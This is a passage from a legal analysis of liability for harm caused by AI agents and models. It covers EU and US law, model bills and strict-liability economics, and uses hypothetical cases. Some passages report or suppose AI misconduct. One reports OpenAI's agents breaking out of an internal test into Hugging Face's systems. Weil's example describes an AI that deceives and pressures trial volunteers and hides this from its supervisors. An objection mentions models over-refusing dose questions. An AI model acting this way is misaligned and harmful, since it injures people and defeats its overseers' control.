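| Model developer | Its model was defective and made the assistant defective |
| Company that substantially modified the assistant without the provider's involvement | It then supplied the modified version or put it into service |
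| Importer, or the provider's authorised representative in the EU | The provider is outside the EU |
| Company that stores, packs or ships the product | The provider is outside the EU and has no importer or representative there |
| Distributor | Nobody can identify a liable company in the EU, and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request |
| Online marketplace | The same as for a distributor, but only if it appeared to be the seller or to control the seller |

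If more than one party is liable, Mira can collect the full sum from any of them. The list works best for physical goods. A downloaded assistant needs no warehouse and may have no importer, so she might have to pursue the company in California.

A company that only uses someone else's agent is not on the list, but one that builds an agent for its own use counts as a manufacturer. So an injured person could use the directive against the café chain if the chain built its purchasing agent itself, but not if it bought the agent. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company also becomes a manufacturer by selling an agent under its own brand. Many businesses that put their logo on another firm's assistant may not realise this.

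### Updates and learning after the sale

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. A toaster maker, for example, isn't responsible for a fault that a repair shop introduces five years later. A software maker can't use this defence while it controls the product, and under the directive, being able to send updates counts as control.

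If the assistant was safe when Mira's host bought it and an update in March made it dangerous, the provider is liable for the update. It is also liable if the danger developed as the assistant learned from its users, or if it failed to supply an update needed to keep the assistant safe. The directive does not require anyone to issue updates, but a provider that stops issuing them may be liable for the resulting harm. If the owner fails to install an available update, the provider may have a defence, because it did not control the installation.

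A deployer that retrains an agent can be treated as its manufacturer. Suppose a hotel adapts the household assistant to run its kitchens, removes the confirmation step and puts the modified assistant into service. If this creates a new danger and changes the assistant's purpose in a way the provider had not foreseen, the hotel counts as the manufacturer of the modified version. The hotel can avoid liability if it proves that the defect was in a part it had not changed.

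### Defences, deadlines and contract terms

The most important defence for AI companies covers development risks. The provider would have to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. What its own staff knew is irrelevant. The defence looks weak in Mira's case, because engineers know that agents misread vague instructions. It could be stronger for a new kind of failure that no researcher had described. But the relevant knowledge includes what emerged while the provider still controlled the product, so research published after the sale can still defeat the defence.

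Complying with the law is a defence only if compliance itself caused the defect. A model developer can avoid liability if the defect came from the provider's design or instructions, for example if the provider told the developer to remove a safety check.

The fault of other people does not reduce what the provider owes Mira. If her host left the board in the oven, Mira can still collect full compensation from the provider. Whether the provider can then recover part of it from the host depends on national law. If Mira herself ignored the smoke alarm and went on eating, the court may reduce her compensation.

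Under the directive, an injured person has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, of the injury, the defect and the company responsible. Her right to sue also expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, but an ordinary update does not. On a strict reading, someone harmed by a small update in the eleventh year could have no claim under the directive, though she might argue that the update was itself a new product.

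Contract terms cannot limit or exclude a company's liability to an injured person, and governments are not allowed to cap it. Terms like those of Company Y, which made Alice responsible for everything its agent did, would therefore not protect the company against a claim under the directive. Companies can still divide the cost among themselves.

### Mira's claim under Articles 9 and 10

Mira has to prove her injury, the defect and the link between them. Her injury is easy to prove, but the other two depend on records in California. Article 9 deals with access to evidence, and Article 10 with what happens when the evidence is missing or too hard to interpret. Her case might go as follows:

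1. **A plausible claim.** Mira sues the provider and submits her hospital records, the oven's log of a remote command at 19:42 and a picture of the host's instruction. She doesn't have to prove her case yet, only make it plausible.
2. **Disclosure.** She asks for the assistant's logs from that evening, the results of its appliance tests and any complaints about similar fires. The court orders the provider to disclose what is necessary and proportionate. It can restrict who sees trade secrets, and can require the provider to present technical material in an understandable form.
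3. **Refusal.** If the provider fails to disclose relevant evidence it has, the court presumes that the assistant was defective.
4. **A broken rule or an obvious malfunction.** If the provider cooperates, Mira can obtain the same presumption by showing that the assistant broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such injuries. She can also do so by showing that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use burned her.
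5. **Excessive difficulty.** If neither applies, the court must still presume a defect if proving one would be excessively difficult for her and she shows that one is likely.
6. **Causation.** Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her burns if such a defect typically causes burns. If this link is also too hard to prove, she need only show that it is likely.
7. **Rebuttal.** The provider can disprove anything the court has presumed, for example with a log showing that the host started the oven by hand.

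The fourth step is uncertain because the provider could argue that its assistant did not malfunction, since running the cleaning cycle is one way to clean a kitchen. The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction, a glass bottle that explodes, is clearer. Mira may therefore depend on the fifth step, which suits AI best because the European Parliament and Council give machine learning as an example of complex technology and specify that a claimant need not explain how an AI system works.

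The fifth step also lowers the standard of proof. Some national courts require a high degree of probability. If Mira's expert thinks a defect is 65% likely, she might lose under that standard but benefit from the presumption. The directive gives no percentage for "likely", so judges in different countries may apply different thresholds.

Missing logs could still hurt Mira's case. The court can presume a defect when the provider withholds evidence it has, but a provider that never kept logs has none to withhold. If the law required the assistant to keep logs, their absence would help her because it would breach a safety rule. The AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, but a household assistant would probably not be one. The provider might therefore be better off keeping no logs than keeping them and refusing to hand them over, although missing logs would also make it easier for Mira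 to show excessive difficulty in proving her case.

The provider can in turn ask the court to make Mira disclose relevant evidence. But the directive gives neither side access to evidence held by companies outside the lawsuit. The model developer may hold the best evidence of why the assistant chose the oven, so Mira would be wise to sue the developer as well.

### What the three victims recover

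Mira can claim her medical costs and lost wages, as well as compensation for pain if national law allows it. Jonas can claim for his destroyed private data, which the directive now covers. The catering company cannot claim anything, even if its evidence is strong.

| Victim | Loss | Result under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Mira | €4,000 of treatment and €2,500 of wages | €6,500, and perhaps more for pain |
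| Jonas | €900 to recover his photos from the disk | €900, and perhaps more for photos he cannot recover |
| Catering company | €12,000 of lost profit | Nothing |

The old law also let people claim for damaged private property, but only above a threshold of €500. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, notes that the threshold has gone, which makes small claims possible, though they are not always worth suing over. Jonas would have no financial loss if he had a free backup. He could not claim for any work files in the same folder, because the directive excludes data used even partly for professional purposes. The rule for physical property is more generous. If the assistant had destroyed the laptop, he could claim for it unless he used it only for work.

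The catering company's claim fails both because the company is not a natural person and because its loss is pure economic loss. A self-employed cook would also get nothing for the lost bookings. But if the assistant had burned her hand and she had missed the same weddings while in hospital, she could claim the €12,000, because income lost as a result of an injury is recoverable.

The dairy whose milk spoiled also recovers nothing. Spoiled milk is property damage, but the dairy is a company and used the milk only for business. Nor does the directive help a consumer whose assistant buys the wrong flight or pays a fraudster. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give an agent their bank login will bear any losses themselves. The directive leaves out much of the harm that today's agents are likely to cause, because most of them handle money, messages and business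 records, and few control physical equipment.

These victims may still sue under other laws. The catering company has a contract with the provider, but the provider's terms might limit compensation to a month's subscription, since the directive's ban on liability waivers covers only claims under the directive. The dairy has no contract and would have to prove negligence or its national equivalent. The European Commission once planned to make this easier to prove.

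### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have helped victims with evidence when they claimed under their national law, but would not have created any new right to compensation.

A court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about the system. If the defendant refused, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care. The court could not have made such an order for other AI systems.

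The proposal would also have let a court presume that the café chain's carelessness led to the agent's act. The dairy would first have had to show that the chain carelessly broke a rule meant to prevent break-ins, that this probably influenced the agent, and that the agent's act spoiled the milk. Because a purchasing agent is not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the link between the carelessness and the act was excessively difficult to prove.

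The dairy would still have had to prove the carelessness, probably without a court order to disclose the agent's logs. The proposal would have covered losses that the product liability directive leaves out, such as discrimination and pure economic loss, but only where national law already compensated them. French law is fairly open to claims for pure economic loss, while German law generally allows them only if the defendant broke a protective statute or acted in an especially improper way. A business that lost only money might therefore have gained from the proposal in France but not in Germany.

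The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, because it saw no prospect of agreement between the Parliament and the member states. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive.

The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 revived the argument. In a parliamentary debate on 22 October, Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal a "big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a new law that would also cover testing and development. Neither directive clearly covers those stages, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before the research model had reached any customer. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a liability framework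 for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, has taken a similar view. But the AI Act mainly imposes duties and fines, and fines don't compensate the person harmed. The centre-right is not entirely united. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir that Axel Voss, a German centre-right member, was among those who had spoken about gaps in the law. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Brussels defended the withdrawal.

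The disclosure orders in the 2022 text apply only to high-risk systems, and agents that buy, book and write code are mostly not high-risk. Bringing the text back would therefore do less than its supporters suggest. A new version would be more useful if it extended the orders to all autonomous agents.

### Countries that have adopted the directive

EU governments must turn the Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will miss the deadline. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, sorted the 27 member states into four groups.

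| Progress in late summer 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps taken | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

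According to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), Germany passed its new product liability law in October. The law takes effect on 9 December. Austria's consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but as of 4 December the government had still not sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky.

Mira is fortunate to have been in Munich. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally can't rely on a directive directly against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim might be able to claim from the state for its delay, but both options are weaker than a clear right against the provider.

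National laws will also differ. Finland makes companies liable even for development risks, while Germany keeps the development-risk defence for most products. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier for claimants to show excessive difficulty. The law firm Reed Smith doubts that the directive permits this, since it generally forbids national rules that are stricter or weaker than its own.

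### An app as a product: Garcia

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. The best-known ruling on an AI application comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. She sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida.

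In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbots expressed. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component. She was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbots' output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

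The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no higher court reviewed the ruling. Other judges may be persuaded by the ruling but don't have to follow it. It seems easier to apply to agents than to chatbots, because when the household assistant turns on an oven, Mira objects to what it did rather than to an idea it expressed.

### Shared fault: Benavides

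*Benavides v. Tesla* reached a verdict. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the vehicle. The crash killed Benavides Leon and badly injured Angulo.

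Her family and Angulo argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and had failed to warn them properly. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator and accepted that he should have been watching the road. In August 2025 a jury found both responsible, McGee for 67% of the harm and Tesla for 33%. It set compensation at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was

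0.33 × $129 million ≈ $43 million.

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing its total to about $243 million. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said after the trial that it would appeal, so the award may not be final. It also argued that a pretrial agreement capped the punitive damages and that it would owe at most about $172 million.

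Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share of the compensation. McGee had settled separately. Under the EU directive, the victims could have collected all $129 million from the manufacturer, because a third party's fault does not reduce its liability. But the directive does not provide for punitive damages, which made up most of the Florida award.

The case also shows the value of disclosure. Tesla said that it could not find important data from the crash, but an expert working for the victims recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla denied deliberately hiding the data. Few victims could afford such an expert, and an agent that runs on its provider's servers leaves no computer at the scene to search.

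A driver using Autopilot must watch the road, so McGee was an obvious person to blame. A passenger in a fully driverless car has no such duty, so juries may place much more of the blame on the companies that build and run those cars.

### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), the bill from Senators Durbin and Hawley, would settle the question in *Garcia* by making every AI system a product under federal law. It has not passed. A victim could claim against the developer in four ways:

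- The developer failed to take reasonable care over the design.
- It failed to take reasonable care over instructions or warnings.
- The system did not live up to an express promise.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer had taken all possible care.

To show careless design, the victim would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design was available, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. The strict liability claim at the end of the list does not have this requirement, so most victims would probably prefer to bring that claim. The bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", which should stop a developer from arguing that the dangerous behaviour was not part of the design.

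Unlike the EU directive, the bill covers financial and reputational harm. But the catering company could not sue under it, because the section that creates the right to sue lists only the federal and state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. Although the bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", Congress would need to add companies to that section for the caterer to be able to sue.

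Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. They would also be liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and could then seek reimbursement from the developer. Otherwise, a court would have to release the deployer once the developer was a party to the case and able to pay. This rule would protect small businesses, but also any deployer that carelessly gave its agent too much access, at least from claims under this law.

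*Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, Durbin and Hawley's summary of the bill, explains that victims would have four years to sue after discovering the harm and its cause. The law would also apply to harm that occurred before its enactment. Developers could not use contract terms to waive victims' rights, and states could pass stronger protections.

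### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

Tsalidis drafted a narrower bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, for the Future of Life Institute to offer to state legislatures. It covers only general-purpose models capable of causing death, serious injury or major disruption if they ran without meaningful human control. It excludes models built for a single task in a limited setting, which probably include some of the systems that drive cars.

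The model's developer would count as the manufacturer, and anything harmful the model produced would count as its product, whether or not anyone foresaw it. State law would still define a defect, but judges would also have to consider how well people could control the model, what security and safety measures the companies had, and how thoroughly the developer had tested it.

The part on control is the most useful for agents. It covers whether people could realistically have intervened in time, given how fast the model acts and whether anyone can undo its actions. An off-switch four menus deep in an app would provide little control over an oven that reaches a dangerous temperature in ten minutes. The same test could apply to an approval button that users press hundreds of times a day, since Anthropic's experiment suggests that most people would approve a dangerous command.

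Under Tsalidis's proposal, developers would have to keep logs, test results and incident reports for at least six years. If a developer could not produce these records, a court could assume that they would have counted against it. This covers companies that never kept logs, a case the EU directive handles badly. However, the judge could choose whether to make that assumption, while a European judge must presume a defect when a company withholds evidence it has.

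### Objections about innovation, open-source software and speech

The worry that liability without fault holds back innovation is more convincing for small companies than for large developers, which can spread the cost over millions of customers. Januschewsky, who works in communications in Austria, planned to open his first app, written with Claude Code, to outside testers. He argues that the new liability matters more than the AI Act for small software firms. If his app destroyed a customer's photos, he would be liable as its manufacturer and could not cap that liability. He probably couldn't pass the cost to Anthropic either, because Claude Code helped write the app but is not a component of it.

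In one concession to small firms, the directive lets a small software maker and a larger company that builds the software into a product agree that the larger company will not seek repayment from the software maker. The victim can still sue either of them. The directive also limits liability to death, physical or psychological injury, property damage and the destruction or corruption of private data, which shields software makers from many costly business claims. This limit helps innovation but hurts victims such as the caterer.

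Open-source developers object that they give software away, often without pay, and cannot control what others do with it. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. The exemption does not cover developers who charge for their software or, in most cases, collect personal data in return. If a company builds exempt software into its assistant, the company is liable for the defects.

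It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that releases a model for free download to attract customers to its paid services. Such a release may well count as commercial activity, and the model's licence may restrict use too much for the model to be open source.

The American proposals are stricter. The AI LEAD Act's definition of a developer makes no exception for people who give their software away. Under the model bill, a developer that publishes a model remains responsible for modifications it should have known the release would make possible. Since people routinely remove the safety training from published models, this could make the original developer liable for much of what the modified models do. The argument for this is that the developer chose to release something it could never recall. The drawback is that companies might stop publishing powerful models. Outside researchers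 use these models to study safety, and Hugging Face used them to investigate the attack on its own systems.

Some object that a lawsuit over a chatbot's words could punish people for ideas. Courts have been reluctant to treat books as defective products for similar reasons. In 1991 an American appeals court rejected a product liability claim from two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The EU Court of Justice reached a similar result in 2021, after an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes and a reader suffered a toxic reaction.

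The new directive keeps this distinction by treating software, but not information, as a product. The sponsors of the AI LEAD Act also state that their bill does not affect expressive speech. The distinction may be hard to apply to a chatbot that gives the horseradish advice, since the advice is information but a defect in the software may have produced it. Judge Conway's approach in *Garcia* offers a partial answer, because a court can examine how a company designed and tested an app without judging the opinions the app produces. If the household assistant only recommended the cleaning cycle and the host started it, the provider could argue that Mira was suing over information. The provider could not plausibly argue this when the assistant itself sent the command to the oven.

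## Strict liability for dangerous activity

Many legal systems make people who carry out an unusually dangerous activity pay for the harm it causes, even if they took every reasonable precaution and their equipment worked perfectly. If a demolition crew's dynamite had sent a rock through Mira's window, she would only have to prove that the blast did the damage, whereas she has to prove that the household assistant was defective. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developers of the most advanced AI should face much the same rule as the demolition crew.

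Such a rule could also cover activities that product liability may miss, such as the internal OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

### From a flooded mine to American law

The rule goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case. Rylands, a mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found disused mine shafts but failed to seal them, and when the reservoir filled, water burst through and flooded Fletcher's mine. Rylands didn't know about the shafts, but the courts held him liable because anyone who collects something on his land that is likely to cause harm if it escapes does so at his own risk. The House of Lords confirmed this in 1868 but limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

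English judges have since narrowed the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*. The use of the land must be extraordinary, and the type of damage must be foreseeable. The rule protects interests in land, so it does not cover personal injury. An AI agent that leaves its sandbox does not physically escape from land, which makes *Rylands* a poor basis for suing an AI company in England.

American courts developed the idea into a broader rule for "abnormally dangerous" activities. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977) lists six factors, including how great the risk is, whether reasonable care can remove it, how common the activity is and how much the community gains from it. The third *Restatement* (2010) reduces these to two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must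 not be in common usage. Blasting meets both conditions, but driving, which kills far more people, does not qualify because it is in common usage.

### Whether advanced AI qualifies

The best argument for treating the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity is that care cannot remove the risk. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) points out that engineers know how to run a nuclear plant safely but not how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. Training such a system also does not seem to be a common activity, since it requires so much computing power that only a few companies do it.

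But an activity can be common even if few companies do it. American courts generally treat power lines as common because nearly everyone depends on them, and a judge might say the same about widely used AI models. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* adds that dangerous capabilities will probably spread to many more developers. It also notes that courts have generally refused to impose this kind of strict liability on companies that sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than on the people who use them.

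Running a dangerous model is therefore a better candidate for strict liability than releasing one. When OpenAI tested its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards off, it carried out the risky activity itself, like a company that sets off its own dynamite. But OpenAI had resumed testing after several warnings, and stronger isolation or an earlier stop might well have prevented the break-in. The easier an accident was to prevent, the stronger the victim's negligence claim, but the harder it is to argue that care could not control the risk. The break-in also caused no physical harm, which is the kind of harm the third *Restatement* addresses.

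Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. That seems right for ordinary assistants and coding agents. A legislature could declare an activity abnormally dangerous, but it would have to specify the activity. Ramakrishnan compares a model that can attack a power grid by itself with one that finds flaws in complicated software and another that finds them in simple software. These models differ only in degree, so he thinks a sensible boundary would depend on weighing risks against reasons for release, as courts already do in negligence cases.

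### How much of a risky activity to do

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, made the best-known economic argument for strict liability. Negligence liability gives people a reason to be careful, but no reason to do less of a risky activity once they are careful. Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a truck driver who takes a much longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The detour puts more pedestrians at risk, but a court deciding negligence would consider only whether he drove carefully.

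Suppose a price-comparison company sends an agent to collect prices from small shops' websites, which sometimes crash under the load. Each round causes an expected €10 of losses, or €4 if the company spends €2 to slow the agent down. The company will slow it down under either rule, because that costs less than the liability it avoids. The table shows the company's profit after the cost of slowing the agent down but before any compensation.

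| Rounds per day | Company's profit | Expected losses to shops | Profit minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €12 | €4 | €8 |
| 2 | €19 | €8 | €11 |
| 3 | €24 | €12 | €12 |
| 4 | €27 | €16 | €11 |
| 5 | €28 | €20 | €8 |

Under negligence, the company pays for none of the crashes because it has taken reasonable care, so it runs all five rounds. Under strict liability, it pays €4 a round and stops after three, because the fourth would add only €3 of profit before that payment. Three rounds also produce the largest total benefit.

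The result changes if other people gain from the activity. If each round saved shoppers €3 that the company couldn't charge for, five rounds would be worth €23 overall and three only €21, so negligence would do better. Ramakrishnan considers this a powerful objection to strict liability for AI models, which people use for so many purposes that developers capture only part of their value. Shavell proposes keeping strict liability and subsidising the benefit. A subsidy of €3 per round would solve the problem in this example, but Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could work out the right subsidy for every useful thing a general-purpose model can do.

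Ramakrishnan also disputes how far Shavell's argument applies to AI. In a 2026 paper, Weil argued that negligence law cannot hold a developer liable for deciding to release a dangerous model if no reasonable precaution would have made the model safer. Ramakrishnan replies that the release itself can be careless. He cites a British judge's 1951 remark that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Pennsylvania's highest court similarly held in 2014 that a company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone. This is a good answer for a single momentous release, but it helps little with the price collector's fifth round, which courts are unlikely to consider careless.

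### Losses larger than the company

Liability deters a company only up to the value of what it owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and must choose one of three safety programmes. The table shows the consequences under strict liability.

| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Company's expected liability | Total cost to the company | Total cost to society |
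|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $50m | $60m | $2,010m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $25m | $75m | $1,050m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $5m | $205m | $400m |

The company's expected liability is the chance of catastrophe multiplied by $5 billion, the most it can lose. It therefore chooses the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is by far the cheapest for society.

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives better incentives here, since a company can hope to escape liability by being careful enough. His figures only partly support this. If a court accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care, the company would pay $50 million for it and owe nothing, which is better than the basic programme's total cost of $60 million. If the court required the comprehensive programme, the company would have to spend $200 million to avoid that $60 million, so it would still choose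 the basic one.

He adds that a negligence rule gives a company's lawyers more influence over its managers, because they can argue that better testing may save the business. Under both rules, however, a developer that has already caused a ruinous loss may take even larger risks to try to earn enough to cover it before the case reaches judgment, because it has little left to lose.

### Weil's punitive damages

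Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which nobody could pay compensation. He would therefore have courts charge developers for that risk earlier, by awarding punitive damages (sums on top of compensation, meant to punish or deter) in smaller cases.

In his example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 of them, at $100,000 each. The jury also finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The punitive damages would be:

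0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

$2 billion ÷ 100 plaintiffs = $20 million each

The company would pay $2.01 billion in total, of which only $10 million compensates for the injuries.

Some injuries are better warnings of catastrophe than others. Weil's formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* takes account of this when it sets one plaintiff's share, S:

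S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- N is the expected harm too large for the company to pay for.
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensation, and CT is all the harm the company could be expected to cause and pay for.
- EP measures how far preventing this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
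- EA is the average of that measure across all injuries.

Suppose the system tricked 50 of the patients into the trial, and the other 50 suffered equal injuries because it misprinted a dose. Deception is a much worse sign, so EP might be 1 for the first group and 0.2 for the second, averaging 0.6. Each deceived patient would receive about $33.3 million and each of the others about $6.7 million, and the total would still be $2 billion.

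The simple example makes the developer bear the full $2 billion risk only if a smaller accident was certain to come first. If the chance was one in ten, then before release the developer would expect to pay only $200 million. Restoring the incentive would require awarding each plaintiff $200 million. The formula allows for this if CT is the harm expected beforehand, but Weil suggests estimating CT from the harm the system has done, which would bring back the lower figure.

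Weil acknowledges that there are also legal barriers. American courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and many AI accidents involve neither. He thinks state courts or legislatures could drop this requirement, but they could not drop the constitutional limits. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, and the award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation. In 2007 the Court held that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case. A charge for risks to the whole population looks vulnerable under that ruling, even if its purpose is deterrence.

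The award also depends on the jury's estimate of the risk, here 0.2%. If the jury had chosen 0.02%, each patient would receive $2 million, and at 2% each would receive $200 million. Weil suggests that safety researchers test whether a model can cause particular catastrophes and how likely it is to try. He replies to sceptics that any regulator also has to estimate such risks, and must do so before seeing how the system fails. But under his formula, the jury must judge the risk from what the company knew or should have known when it trained or deployed the system, so the jury loses some of the advantage of hindsight.

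Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe much less likely. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts this danger and relies on the EP term to reduce it, since companies would pay most for the injuries most closely tied to catastrophic risk. He concedes that the scheme works badly if a catastrophe is likely to happen without a smaller accident first. According to Harvard College (2026), he was still advocating the proposal in February, along with strict liability and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

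### The ARCH Act

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill for American states. It would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, so a judge would not have to apply the *Restatement* test. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (July 2026), the institute explains that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when only the developer has access to the evidence. Unlike Tsalidis's product liability bill, the ARCH Act requires proof of neither.

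**Harm threshold.** The Act covers harm from an AI model that reaches any of these levels:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness for at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of anything else whose disruption would be debilitating for the state
- more than $1 billion in property damage

The Act counts deaths and injuries from a single event or from all of a developer's models over 12 months. If an assistant gave fatally wrong medical advice to 100 people in separate conversations, their deaths could therefore qualify, although most people wouldn't call them a single catastrophe. The family of the fortieth person to die might have to wait months to learn whether it could sue under the Act.

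The Act makes frontier developers liable. A frontier developer is a company that has carried out a training run of more than 10^26 computing operations and develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. A frontier model must handle at least two kinds of mental task and be capable of catastrophic harm. The computing threshold is in brackets so that each state can change it. A company that achieved the same abilities with less computing power would not be covered. Parent companies are also liable if they manage the development, but passive investors are not.

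The Act does not apply to independent deployers, companies that build products on someone else's model, resellers, cloud providers, toolmakers, users or universities. They can still face claims under other laws. For example, the café chain could be sued for negligence if it carelessly gave an agent access to a power company's controls.

**Open-weight releases.** Under the bill, a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use or modified version for five years after release. The general rule also covers these developers, but without the foreseeability requirement or the five-year limit, so a court would have to decide whether the narrower clause limits their liability. The narrower clause also refers to a "high-capability AI model", which the bill does not define.

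**Contribution between developers.** Victims can collect full damages from any frontier developer whose work contributed to the harm. Suppose one developer trains a model, another makes it much better at planning, and the improved model causes $3 billion of damage. The victims could collect the whole sum from the first developer. If a court found that the second developer had caused 60% of the harm, the first could recover $1.8 billion from the second, provided the second was still solvent.

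Victims could sue individually or as a class, within six years of discovering the injury. The state attorney general could seek up to $5 million per violation, with no cap when the harm involves critical infrastructure. Contracts could not force victims into arbitration or make other businesses cover a developer's liability. The Act would apply even if the catastrophe happened elsewhere and someone in the state merely had access to the model. Developers would probably challenge that clause in court.

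The Illinois safe harbour bill has a similar threshold but would shield developers from some of the claims that the ARCH Act would create. Congress could displace both. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

### Objections and replies

The ARCH Act sets no limit on compensation. Critics of strict liability fear that unlimited liability would keep useful systems off the market or make them less helpful. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If its developer had to pay whenever someone used the answer for self-harm, the model might refuse such questions far too often. He also describes a model that teaches programming to someone who later uses those skills to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. Few people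 would hold the developer responsible for the theft.

These examples are strong objections to strict liability for all AI harm. They are weaker objections to the ARCH Act, because one theft or overdose would not reach its threshold. They still partly apply, because the Act counts harm over 12 months, and a model with millions of users may contribute to 100 deaths in that time while preventing many more. Weil responds more generally that strict liability discourages only activities whose risks exceed their benefits, and that subsidies can reward benefits to the public.

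If developers always pay for harm, the companies that deploy their models may become careless. The ARCH Act leaves deployers open to negligence claims, but victims would usually find it easier to sue the developer. The Act gives the developer a right to contribution only from other developers, and it voids contracts that would make a deployer repay the developer. Unless other state law let the developer recover money from the deployer, a deployer that switched off every safety check might pay nothing.

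Strict liability also treats careful and careless firms alike once an accident has happened. Supporters can reply that careful firms should have fewer accidents and so pay less over time. This argument holds for car crashes, which are frequent enough for the difference to show. But a developer may never cause a catastrophe, or may cause one that destroys the company, so how much it pays could depend more on luck than on care.

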